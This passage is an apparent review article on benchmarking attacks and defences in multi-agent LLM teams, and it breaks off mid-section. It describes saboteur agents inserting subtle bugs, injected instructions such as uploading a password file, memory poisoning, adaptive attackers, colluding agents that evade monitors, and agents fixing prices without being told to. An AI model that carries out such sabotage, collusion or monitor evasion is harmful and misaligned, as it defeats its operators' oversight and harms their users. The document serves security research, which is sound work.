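# Hard collaborative tasks as a requirement for testing attacks and defences in multi-agent LLM systems

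## How attacks and defences in teams of AI agents are tested

In current AI research, a multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work together on a task by exchanging messages or sharing files. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text and code in response to text. These teams write software and search code for security holes, and each added agent gives an attacker another way in. Researchers build a team, attack it, often by making one agent sabotage the work, and count how many tasks the team still completes. Then they add a defence and count again.

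### Agents and teams

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions specified in that text, such as running code or searching the web, and feeds the results back to the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is the agent's backbone model.

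*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the loop in which an agent acts and observes the result. At step t, the agent has a history h(t), which begins with the task description. The model chooses an action a(t) = π(h(t)), where π is the model's way of deciding. The environment E returns an observation o(t) = E(a(t)), and the action and observation are added to the history to make h(t+1). Two agents with the same backbone model can therefore behave quite differently if their instructions, tools and histories differ.

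*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems, defines these systems as having at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The participants may all run on the same model, but a single agent that checks its own work does not qualify. The boundary between agents is what matters for security, because that is where one agent has to decide how far to trust what another sends.

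Developers connect agents in a few common ways. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next and nothing flows back. In a star, an orchestrator splits the task, gives the pieces to workers and merges what they return. In a mesh, any agent can message any other. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote.

How a team is arranged affects how much one bad agent can damage the result. Huang, Zhou and colleagues, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), put faulty agents into teams with three different structures. Performance dropped by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others who also talk to each other, by 23.7% in a plain chain, and by 10.5% in the third structure. Agents that share a model or a source tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them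 is weaker evidence than it looks.

### A coding team with a saboteur

For example, four agents might write software in a chain. A planner turns the user's request into a design, an engineer secretly controlled by an attacker writes the code, a tester reviews it and lists faults, and a fixer corrects them.

In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a longer planning stage. They replaced the engineer's role description with that of a "Mischievous Software Engineer", who was told to insert subtle bugs such as off-by-one errors, inverted comparisons and swapped indices. The code still had to run without syntax errors. The other agents kept their normal instructions and were not warned.

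### The main threats

The attacker may be the user, who can ask the coding team for malware, perhaps in harmless-looking pieces so that no single agent sees the whole request.

In a prompt injection, an attacker outside the team hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose the planner opens a bug report containing the sentence "also upload the password file". The planner may copy that line into the design, and the engineer will then receive it from an agent it trusts. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2025) describes injections that copy themselves from message to message until every agent produces what the attacker wants.

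A compromised agent, like the engineer above, keeps its place in the team while serving the attacker. An attacker could compromise an agent through an injection or by supplying a model with a hidden backdoor. Experimenters often skip this step and write the malicious instructions themselves, as McAllister and colleagues did. Their results therefore measure the damage after a compromise, but not how hard it would be to compromise an agent.

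An attacker can also tamper with the messages between agents without altering the agents themselves. For example, the tester reports an inverted comparison, but the attacker changes the message to tell the fixer that the code is fine. Similarly, an attacker can impersonate the manager and send orders to a worker.

Collusion is when two or more agents coordinate against the purpose of the team or its owner. If the tester colludes with the engineer, it approves the engineer's bug and the fixer never gets a report. Agents can also begin to collude without an attacker. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct channel,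 the agents still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

### The main defences

The easiest defence is for the developer to instruct each agent to treat retrieved text as information only and to refuse orders that fall outside the sender's role. Ko and colleagues report that such safeguards can slow the spread of malicious commands, but often reduce the team's performance somewhat.

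A detector flags an agent, a message or an action as malicious. Some detectors are classifiers that look for odd patterns in who sends what to whom, and others use a second language model to judge. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a second model this way. When an action would normally need the user's approval, a reviewer model checks it against a written policy. The system refuses the action if the reviewer times out or returns a garbled answer.

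Once a detector has flagged an agent, the system can remove it or cut its connections. Yang and colleagues stress that this stops further harm but does not repair the damage already done. For example, an engineer agent's files remain in the workspace after the agent is removed, and other agents may already have built on them.

Isolation is meant to prevent untrusted content from doing damage. Of the coding systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, OpenHands wraps text from a code repository in markers that label it as untrusted, and Hermes scans the instruction files it finds in a project and blocks any that match a known injection pattern. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, so that a fooled agent can do less damage.

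A correction stage repairs the work without trying to identify which agent is at fault, as the tester and fixer do in the coding team. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tried two versions, one that let every agent challenge the others' outputs and one that added an inspector to review and correct messages. These recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made.

### The measures

If the coding team completes 90 of 100 tasks with an honest engineer, its honest-team success is 90%. Papers also call this measure benign utility.

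The team then repeats the same 100 tasks with the compromised engineer, who plants a bug every time. The attacker's goal is a delivered program that contains the bug. The tester and fixer remove the bug in 60 runs and miss it in 40, so the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal, is 40%. If all 40 sabotaged programs fail and the 60 repaired ones pass at the usual rate of 90%, the team passes 54 tasks. The attack drop is the honest team's success rate minus the success rate under attack, which here is 90 − 54 = 36 percentage points. It is smaller than the attack success rate because four of the 40 sabotaged tasks would have failed even without the attack.

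Attack success rate and attack drop can differ completely. An engineer agent that leaks a password while writing perfect code has an attack success rate of 100% but causes no attack drop. Attack drop is therefore a suitable measure of sabotage, but thefts need to be counted directly.

McAllister and colleagues measured how much sabotage lowered a team's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests. They used the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, a model anyone can download. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough guide to its size.) The honest team solved 160 problems. The sabotaged team solved 72 without a fixer, a drop of 53.7 percentage points, and 159 with a tester and fixer at the end of the chain, a drop of 0.6 points.

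Attack success rates are harder to compare between papers. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found 13 that compute the rate themselves, using different units and definitions of success. For example, if an injection reaches all four members of the coding team and fools exactly one of them in every run, its success rate is 25% when counted per agent and 100% when counted per run.

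Tests of a detector also need to measure its false positive rate, the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. Over 100 honest runs, a detector judges the four agents 400 times. If it raises eight false alarms, its false positive rate is 2% per agent, but it may disturb up to 8% of the runs. If the system removes each flagged agent and the task then fails, the team loses about seven of its 90 successes even when nobody is attacking. False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 runs in 10,000 are under attack and the detector catches 70% of those. It raises seven correct alarms and, at the same false positive rate, about 800 false ones.

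### Teams in use in late 2026

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven leading coding agents, in versions from July 2026, and found that nine can run several agents as a team. These teams are usually arranged as a star, in which a parent agent starts workers and collects their results. OpenAI offers developers the same design, with a main agent that runs up to six subagents at once by default, and its example code uses GPT-6 Astra. When the team has a workspace, all its agents share one set of files, so a compromised subagent could alter what the others read.

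Meshes are newer. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent and teammates that message each other directly and claim jobs from a shared list. The feature is still experimental, and users have to switch it on. Some teams are already large. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) mentions 16 Claude agents that built a 100,000-line C compiler. Anthropic had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings on a shared forum. Developers also use separate reviewers, like the tester in the running example. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes from a November event for heavy users of agents, reports that code reviewers who never saw the original discussion regularly find an option that the first agent had not considered.

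These teams often run on frontier models, meaning those among the strongest available at the time, though not in every role. In Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it, but users can also send routine work to Haiku, a faster and cheaper Anthropic model. When the main conversation runs on Fable, the built-in agent that searches code runs on either Opus or Fable, depending on how the user connects. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide written for an earlier generation of models, recommends GPT-5.5 for demanding agents and GPT-5.4-mini for lighter work. A team in real use may therefore have a frontier model directing cheaper ones.

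The sabotage experiment on the coding team used much weaker models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Researchers loosely call such models small, a term that covers downloadable models of up to about 30 billion parameters and the cheapest tier that a laboratory sells. The tasks were short programming exercises, and the best of these models could already solve nearly all of them. Deployed teams work on whole codebases with far stronger models, so it is unclear how far results from small models on easy tasks apply to them.

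## The case for requiring hard tasks that need a team

There is a simple argument that experiments with small models on easy tasks cannot show how the teams in use today would cope with an attack:

1. Stronger models follow, resist and repair attacks differently from weaker ones.
2. On an easy task, one working agent can do the whole job, so an attack on another agent shows little effect.
3. Developers use teams for work that is hard for a single agent.
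4. Therefore, results from small models on easy tasks do not establish how current systems behave under attack.

This argument combines premises that researchers state separately, usually in an introduction or a list of limitations. No known paper states the whole requirement. The argument allows that an attack that works on a team of small models may well work on a team of frontier models, and concludes only that tests on small models alone can't establish this.

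A benchmark that avoided the problem would need frontier models and tasks that are both frontier-hard and team-dependent. A task is frontier-hard if the strongest current models fail it often, but not always. It is team-dependent if a full team clearly beats a single agent with the same model, tools and budget, or if a single agent cannot complete it at all. A task can have either property without the other. If two agents each hold half of a password, only the pair can produce the whole, but the task is easy for almost any model. Most frontier models may fail at a difficult proof, yet a team of four may do no better on it than one agent.

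### Stronger models respond differently to attacks

A model that follows instructions well also follows an attacker's instructions well. In the sabotage experiment by McAllister and colleagues, the malicious engineer did no measurable damage when every agent ran on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, because that model failed most of the problems anyway. Larger Qwen models did more damage but were also better at repairing it, so the loss stayed small at every size when the team included a tester and a fixer. Since sabotage and repair both improve with model size, it is hard to predict which will have the larger effect in a team of frontier models. McAllister and colleagues call the behaviour of models above 100 billion parameters "the most pressing open question".

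Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, tested some of the frontier models of the time. Each team has a planner, which reads the situation and writes a step-by-step plan, and an executor, which uses tools to carry it out. The 84 user tasks are office chores, such as paying a bill, or checking a hotel's rating and booking a room if the rating is above 4. Another 120 tasks are attacks, in which the user asks the team to do something harmful, leak private data or waste resources. Across six pairings of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, the teams carried out between 81% and 93% of the harmful requests.

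Dong and colleagues conclude that, within a model family, the pairings that complete more user tasks also carry out more attacks. The evidence is thin for the GPT models. GPT-5 directing GPT-5-nano completed about 72% of user tasks and 82.5% of harmful requests, while GPT-5 directing GPT-5-mini completed 70% and 81%, and differences that small could be chance. The pairing of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano carried out the most harmful requests of the three, but it completed the fewest user tasks in a separate experiment that gave the teams more rounds. The Gemini models fit the conclusion better, since the pairing that did best on user tasks in that experiment was also the easiest to attack.

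Dong and colleagues gave the attacks specific to teams a weaker test. When they planted instructions in the messages between planner and executor, they used only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the GPT pair, a harmful instruction succeeded 82% of the time when it entered at the planner's input and 61% when it entered in the planner's message to the executor. It is unclear whether GPT-5 as the planner would have noticed more of these instructions.

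A weak model also hurts a team more in some roles than in others. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the team completed only about 30% of user tasks, even with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor, it completed around 50%. A team of only cheap models is therefore a poor stand-in for the common setup in which a frontier model directs cheaper ones.

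Resistance to attacks also varies between models, and it depends on where the malicious instruction appears. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) ran 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks on teams of four agents working in news, education, finance, healthcare and law, and compared ten backbone models. When the malicious instruction was part of the user's own request, all ten were vulnerable, and the attack succeeded between 70% and 94% of the time in teams led by an orchestrator. When the instruction was hidden in a tool's output, the attack succeeded 15.6% of the time on proprietary models and 39.2% on open ones.

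Part of that gap may reflect weak capability rather than resistance to attacks. The hidden instructions worked only 4% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but that model made 21% of the tool calls that the harmless tasks required, so it may have failed the attacker's task for the same reason that it failed the user's. GPT-4o is stronger evidence of resistance, since it made 79% of the required calls and had an attack success rate of 8%. Even so, that rate rose to 50% when the agents took turns in a fixed order instead of working under an orchestrator.

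Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave especially erratic results when Kavathekar and colleagues tested teams of agents built with two software frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. They scored each team's safety from 0 to 100, giving credit for refusing harmful instructions. With agents working in sequence, Llama scored 91.5 in CrewAI and 13.9 in AutoGen, while GPT-4o scored 37.5 and 25.3. Small size alone does not explain Llama's swing, since Qwen3-8B scored 15.5 and 18.5. An experimenter who had tested only Llama in CrewAI would have concluded that such teams are quite safe, although the high score came largely from a small model refusing more often.

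The effect of model strength depends on the attack. Stronger models are better at sabotage, the better proprietary ones seem to ignore more of the instructions hidden in tool output, and neither kind reliably refuses a malicious user. No single correction would therefore let us predict a frontier model's results from a small model's.

### Easy tasks can hide the damage

Suppose the coding team from earlier has to write a function that reverses a list, and the compromised engineer swaps two indices. The tester can easily work out the correct output, and the fixer can rewrite the function from scratch without the engineer's help. The attack has worked on the engineer, but the team still delivers a correct program. If the same engineer had spent a week's worth of work on one part of a compiler, the fixer could not simply rewrite it from scratch.

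An, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *ACIArena* that a single working agent can be enough to complete a simple task, "masking the effect of compromised agents on system performance". This is a problem for measuring sabotage, but much less so for measuring theft.

To reduce masking, An and colleagues had a language model rate candidate tasks, and kept those it rated as complex, easy to split into parts and unambiguous. Of these researchers, they come closest to requiring hard tasks that need a team. But a rating is only the model's judgement of whether a task suits a team. Giving the same task to one agent would test this directly. The candidates came from existing question sets such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval, and even the hardest HumanEval problem requires only a short piece of Python that one agent can write.

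A later experiment on a different attack gives some indirect support. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) studied teams of three agents that debate a question and save the records of successful debates for later use. One malicious agent helps the team answer an early question correctly, but inserts a false "correction" that applies to a future question. When that question arrives, the system retrieves the old record, and the honest agents read the false claim as part of a past success.

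Once the team had retrieved a poisoned record, it gave the attacker's chosen answer on 38% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on reasoning, and 82.5% of questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Both figures cover only questions the team answered correctly when nobody attacked it. Ahn and Chang suggest that agents resist better on MMLU-Pro because they can rederive the answer themselves.

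If that is right, an agent that can redo the work is hard to mislead, and tests on such work will understate the danger. The honest team's success rate alone would not show this, since it was 83% on both sets. The danger depends on whether the honest agents can check the claim independently. Poisoned records would probably be more dangerous on problems too large for any agent to redo, but Ahn and Chang used multiple-choice questions and did not test this.

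A second reason to want tasks that need a team is that an attack may succeed against a team even when the team plays no part in its success. For example, a planner that obeys an instruction hidden in a bug report might obey it just as readily when working alone. Yang and colleagues call this an inherited effect, and distinguish it from cases where interaction between agents makes an attack worse or makes it possible in the first place. Their test is to remove the interaction and see whether the effect persists. That comparison is easy to run when one agent can do the whole task, so this point does not by itself require hard tasks. But it does mean that a benchmark has to show what the other agents contribute, both to the work and to the failure. Collusion is an exception because it requires more than one agent, so it has no single-agent baseline.

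### Teams are meant for difficult work

Several researchers assume that developers use teams where one agent would struggle. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) write that developers increasingly deploy teams "for complex, long-horizon tasks". Dong and colleagues write that teams handle real tasks that individual models struggle with, such as software development and scientific discovery. Kavathekar and colleagues link the spread of teams to the growing complexity of tasks.

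These statements come from introductions, and none is based on measurements of what deployed teams do. The 16 agents that built a C compiler and the 45 that searched for vulnerabilities fit the description, but developers also use several agents to finish sooner or to hand routine work to a cheaper model. A large project does not necessarily need a team, since one agent with the same total budget might also finish it.

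The argument can still hold if only some important teams do work that no single member could easily redo, because sabotage would be hardest to notice and repair in those teams. An easy benchmark may be realistic for a team that only sorts email.

### The tasks and models in recent studies

Two more studies show what researchers have typically tested. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) trained a detector to rank the agents in a debate and ignore the least credible. The debates used questions from six existing sets. *Among Us* (2026) put malicious models into groups that collaborate in four ways, from exchanging text to combining the models' weights. The paper notes that its conclusions may not carry over to proprietary systems.

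The table compares these with the studies already described. It covers only a selection of studies, so it cannot show how common each choice is across the field.

| Study | Date | Tasks | Backbone models | Were the strongest models of that month tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Pan | October 2025 | GSM8K, MMLU and four other question sets | Qwen2.5-72B; Qwen3-235B for the attacker | No |
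| Dong and colleagues | October 2025 | Banking, Slack, travel and office chores | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude and DeepSeek models | Partly: GPT-5 for user tasks and direct attacks, only cheaper models for injections |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | November 2025 | Multi-step tasks with simulated tools in five fields | Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B | No |
| *Among Us* | February 2026 | Ten datasets | Includes models with editable weights | Probably not |
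| An and colleagues | April 2026 | Selected mathematics, coding, science and medical problems | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B | No |
| McAllister and colleagues | June 2026 | HumanEval | Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | No |
| Hagag and colleagues | September 2026 | Coding, browser and desktop work, customer service, resource allocation | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama | Close to it |
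| Ahn and Chang | November 2026 | MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA, MedMCQA | GPT-5.4-nano, Gemma4-31B | No |

Most of these studies used models well behind the best available at the time. Kavathekar and colleagues describe the models they tested as "state-of-the-art", although Dong and colleagues had run GPT-5 a month earlier. An and colleagues explain that they could not afford to evaluate GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Using older models limits what a reader can conclude about systems in use now, though it is not a sign of careless work.

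Hagag and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample. Their agents use GPT-5.4 and other large models and work in real codebases, browsers and desktop environments, so the complaint about weak models and toy tasks mostly doesn't apply. The complaint about teams still partly applies, because they built much of their suite by adapting single-agent benchmarks. In some scenarios they divide one task among several specialists, but one agent with all the tools might do it just as well.

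The same doubt applies to the two benchmarks with office-style tasks. Kavathekar and colleagues designed each harmless task to involve at least two or three agents, but did so by giving each agent different tools. The tools are also simulated. For example, the tool for posting to X only reports that the post succeeded. Dong and colleagues took their tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for single agents, and removed some that never succeeded. This is sensible because a task that always fails cannot show whether an attack made things worse. But it can also remove tasks that were too hard for the models available at the time, which are the tasks needed to test later frontier models.

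### Which of the recurring tasks are saturated

Studies in this literature repeatedly use four question sets: GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. None of the eight studies ran a frontier model from late 2026 on these sets, but the scores of much weaker models are enough to judge whether three of them are saturated.

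| Question set | Score without an attack | Models | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.6% | Chain of agents on Qwen 3.5 27B | Yes |
| GSM8K | About 97–98% | Debating agents on Qwen2.5-72B | Yes |
| MMLU | About 97–98% | Debating agents on Qwen2.5-72B | Very likely |
| GPQA | 16–46% on selected science problems | Five kinds of team on GPT-4o-mini | These scores cannot settle it |

The HumanEval score comes from McAllister and colleagues. The GSM8K and MMLU scores are the baselines that Feng and Pan report for debates without an attacker. These baselines come from teams rather than single models and may not match scores on the full sets. Still, if a 2024 model can reach them in a debate, current frontier models should have little trouble doing so. The GPQA range, from An and colleagues, is for a cheap 2024 model on problems chosen for their complexity, so it doesn't show that GPQA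 is still hard for frontier models.

An attack can still lower scores on a saturated benchmark. A team that normally scores 98% can lose more points than one that scores 50%, and the malicious engineer caused a very large drop on HumanEval when the team had no fixer. But a model strong enough to saturate the benchmark can also redo another agent's work. When a team of such models survives an attack, its defence may have worked, or the task may have been easy enough for one honest agent to do alone.

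## The case for cheap models, ordinary tasks and wider threat coverage

A safety researcher with a fixed budget can run a few teams of frontier models on long, difficult projects, or run teams of cheap models through hundreds of short tasks under different attacks. The case against requiring hard tasks is that researchers usually learn more from the short runs. Nobody has tried most combinations of attack, defence and team structure, and cheap models may be good enough to reveal many of the failures. Some experiments also require open-weight models, whose parameters researchers can download and change. Many deployed teams probably do routine work, so an easy task may be a fair test of them.

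### Untested threats

Audits of existing benchmarks find large gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks on language models by target and technique into a grid of 24 cells, and finds that three major benchmarks together cover six. The grid is about language models in general, but evaluations of agents have gaps too. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most use a fixed attack strategy, whereas a real attacker would watch how the agent responds and adjust. Some well-known benchmarks also test agents one at a time, so they can't show a compromise spreading through a team.

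Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also tested a defence. In all but two of the 44, no agent joined or left the team during a run, although deployed teams often start new agents as they work. Yang and colleagues still describe the coverage of attacks and defences as broad, which partly undercuts the claim that coverage is too narrow. They worry more about missing comparisons. Of 21 works on attacks that could also affect a single agent, only six ran a single agent to see whether the team made any difference.

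The gap is even larger in the laboratories' own safety documents. Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that the reports published with new models contained almost no tests of several agents together. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

Wider coverage would not make the results more current, though. Twelve of the 44 evaluations report no information about their models, so readers may be unable to tell how dated those results are.

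### ORBIT

ORBIT, released in September 2026, shows what wider coverage can find. Hagag and colleagues built it on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, so that researchers could change one part of an experiment and keep the rest fixed. They believe the field is short of reusable test software rather than ideas for attacks. Each experiment combines one choice from each of six layers:

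- Setup: the agents, their models and tools, who can message whom, and how much each agent sees of the others' work.
- Scenario: the task and the sandbox in which the agents work.
- Attack: what the attacker knows and controls, when it acts, and what counts as success.
- Defence: the protections in place, which researchers can combine.
- Execution: the order in which the agents take turns.
- Evaluation: the scoring, often by a language model acting as judge.

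ORBIT's scenarios cover browser use, coding, desktop use, customer service and cooperative allocation, in which agents divide up things like hospital appointments or software jobs. The attacks it supports are harmful requests from the user, prompt injection, compromised agents and collusion. The published experiments cover about 90 conditions, a small part of what the software allows, and leave out customer service and prompt injection.

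The main result comes from a coding scenario in which several GPT-5.4 agents fix separate issues in one shared repository. In the attacked runs, either one compromised agent or a colluding pair also tries to add a security vulnerability. Hagag and colleagues compared four defences. The simplest adds a security warning to each agent's prompt. A monitor running on the much cheaper GPT-5 Nano scores every message and tool call separately and blocks the suspicious ones. A guardian does the same but also sees the agent's history. In the dual-LLM defence, a model without tools summarises untrusted content before the working agent sees it.

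| Defence | Attack success, one compromised agent | Attack success, colluding pair | Issues resolved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Security warning | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% | 52% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The monitor cut the success rate of a single compromised agent by 60 percentage points but had no measurable effect on the colluding pair. Each attack figure comes from only 50 runs, but the gap between the two effects is too large to plausibly be due to chance (95% interval for the gap: 40 to 80 points). Testing only the single compromised agent would have made the monitor look very effective. Changing the type of attack was enough to expose the failure, without making the task harder.

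The defences also interfered with the agents' work in different ways. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of the runs without an attack, but the agents tried again and completed about as much work as they did without the monitor. The dual-LLM defence blocked nothing but lowered the share of issues resolved by about nine percentage points.

ORBIT's attacks were fixed templates that did not adapt to the defences. Hagag and colleagues say this probably makes the defences look better than they are. Their main table uses whichever model was easiest to attack in each scenario: Qwen3-235B for harmful browser requests, GPT-4o for malware requests, GPT-5.4 for the shared repository, and two mini models for dividing up software jobs. Differences between scenarios may therefore come from the models. The comparison between one compromised agent and a colluding pair avoids this problem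 because both used GPT-5.4.

ORBIT also provides good evidence for the other side. Hagag and colleagues call model choice "the largest single factor we measured". They gave single agents 100 harmful tasks from BrowserART, a browser benchmark, with no defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 0% of them, GPT-5.4 3%, Qwen3-235B 17% and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 27%. However, this ranking of factors rests on one scenario, and the security warning had a slightly larger effect. It lowered the success rate on a Qwen team from 36% to 7%, a drop of 29 points, compared with a gap of 27 points between the best and worst models.

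Still, a defence that helps Qwen a great deal can do little for a model that already refuses nearly every request. None of the four defences measurably lowered attack success on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 in the browser scenario. The best argument for wider coverage is the monitor's failure against collusion, but that result came from a model close to the frontier working on real code, where the honest team resolved only 55.5% of the issues. That experiment already met much of the requirement for hard tasks, although each agent had its own issue to fix and so did not really need the others.

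### Different team structures

An earlier study, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, April 2026), found that the structure of the agent team made a very large difference. It ran three benchmarks built for single agents in 13 configurations, which varied how the agents divided the work, who could talk to whom, and how much of each other's history they could see. The attacker was always the user, who asked for something harmful. GPT-4o ran in every configuration, and five other models ran on some or all of the benchmarks.

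The table gives the share of harmful tasks that a single agent completed and the highest share that any team completed.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o, worst team | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (100 browser tasks) | 10% | 38% | 0% | 3% |
| RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malware) | 9.4% | 42.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| OS-Harm (44 desktop tasks) | 4.5% | 18.2% | 11.4% | 15.9% |

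With GPT-4o, the most dangerous browser team had an orchestrator and two specialists. It completed nearly four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent, and slightly more of the harmless ones (95.2% against 92.9%), so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the danger. Among teams of four specialists, the most dangerous structure was the star in the browser and the chain for malware. Testing only one structure could not have shown these differences, however hard the tasks.

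But almost all of the effect in the browser and malware tests disappears with GPT-5.4. A developer who chose a structure based on the GPT-4o results would have avoided a danger that barely exists for the newer model. On the desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 got worse in some teams, but the rise from 11.4% to 15.9% amounts to two tasks out of 44.

The desktop results are another case of a weak model looking safe, which is a risk of testing on older models. GPT-5.4 working alone completed more harmful tasks than GPT-4o, probably because GPT-4o could hardly use the desktop. It completed 2% of the harmless desktop tasks, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4.

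GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model from the newer generation, completed at most 5% of the harmful browser tasks in any configuration, while the open model Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% in a team. Hagag and colleagues attribute such differences to safety training. If they are right, a recent cheap model may be a better stand-in for a frontier model than an expensive model from two years ago, at least for harmful requests.

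### Attackers that adapt

A frontier model can also look safe because the attacker gave up too soon. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 21 mostly routine jobs, such as reviewing an expense claim or drafting replies to support tickets. In each job, the attacker was a language model that controlled one piece of the input. It wrote an attack, read the defender's answer and tried again, up to 15 times. The defender remembered nothing between attempts. Each of the three models played both attacker and defender, across 945 contests in total.

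On the first attempt, the attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.9% of the time against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range for 15 attempts, 8.3% to 19.0%. Success was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so more attempts could push these rates higher.

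Extra attempts alone do not explain the rise. In a separate test on three of the jobs, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that had as many attempts but could not see the earlier ones won none.

This is probably the best evidence for putting coverage first. A benchmark that used strong models and tried each attack only once would have made the models look almost impossible to fool. The jobs were also easy, so a task can be simple to do and still difficult to do safely. The ranking of the models depended on the job, and a benchmark with only one of these jobs would have been misleading. When Jain and colleagues ran more contests with Opus attacking, Opus as defender leaked a secret in 38 of 60 contests and GPT-5.4 in 14. When the job was deciding whether to accept a research paper, Gemini gave in 47 times out of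 60 and Opus never did.

The reply is that adaptive tests need strong models as attackers. Across all defenders, Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Some of that gap may reflect refusals, which Jain and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. A weak attacker, or one that refuses to write attacks, makes every defender look safer.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the exact inputs from successful attacks. These worked again 67% of the time on the same model, but only 12% of the time on a different one. A stock of attacks developed against one cheap model may therefore be of little use for testing others. Every defender was a single agent without tools, so the experiment can't show how much a team would help or hurt.

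### More runs for the same money

Small models let researchers run experiments at a scale that few could afford with frontier models. If an attack succeeds in a share p of n independent runs, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a success rate of 30%, the margin is about 13 percentage points with 50 runs and about 1.3 with 5,000. In ORBIT, the dual-LLM defence lowered collusion from 30% to 24%, but 50 runs are too few to tell whether the drop was due to chance. A batch of 50 costs about $41, so a precise answer for every combination would soon become expensive.

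Jain and colleagues also held a competition on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Entrants wrote attack or defence programs to run around the model, and the final rounds had 18,422 contests. Although the model never changed, attack success varied by 26.5 percentage points between defending programs and by 23.3 points between attacking ones. The software around a model is therefore worth testing too, and a cheap model lets researchers test many more versions of it.

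More runs on a cheap model reduce the error due to chance, but not the error from using that model to estimate how often attacks succeed on a different one, such as Opus. When Jain and colleagues ran their baseline programs on gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven of the 21 jobs. The average over all 21 must have been at least 28%, well above the rates for the three larger models, although the attackers also differed.

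A sensible compromise would be to search widely with cheap models and repeat the important comparisons on frontier models. The study of team structures did roughly this, running GPT-4o in every configuration and adding other models where the budget allowed. However, researchers may never repeat a test that looked harmless on a cheap model. The desktop tasks, for example, looked fairly harmless with GPT-4o because it was not capable enough to do much damage.

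### Experiments that need open weights

With open weights, researchers can train a malicious agent instead of prompting one, and the trained agent may behave differently from a prompted one. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-NEXT-80B on bad advice and insecure code. They put these agents into three simulations alongside copies trained on good advice and secure code. The agents sold products on social media, ran competing chatbot services or fished a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the first version a single report removed the target.

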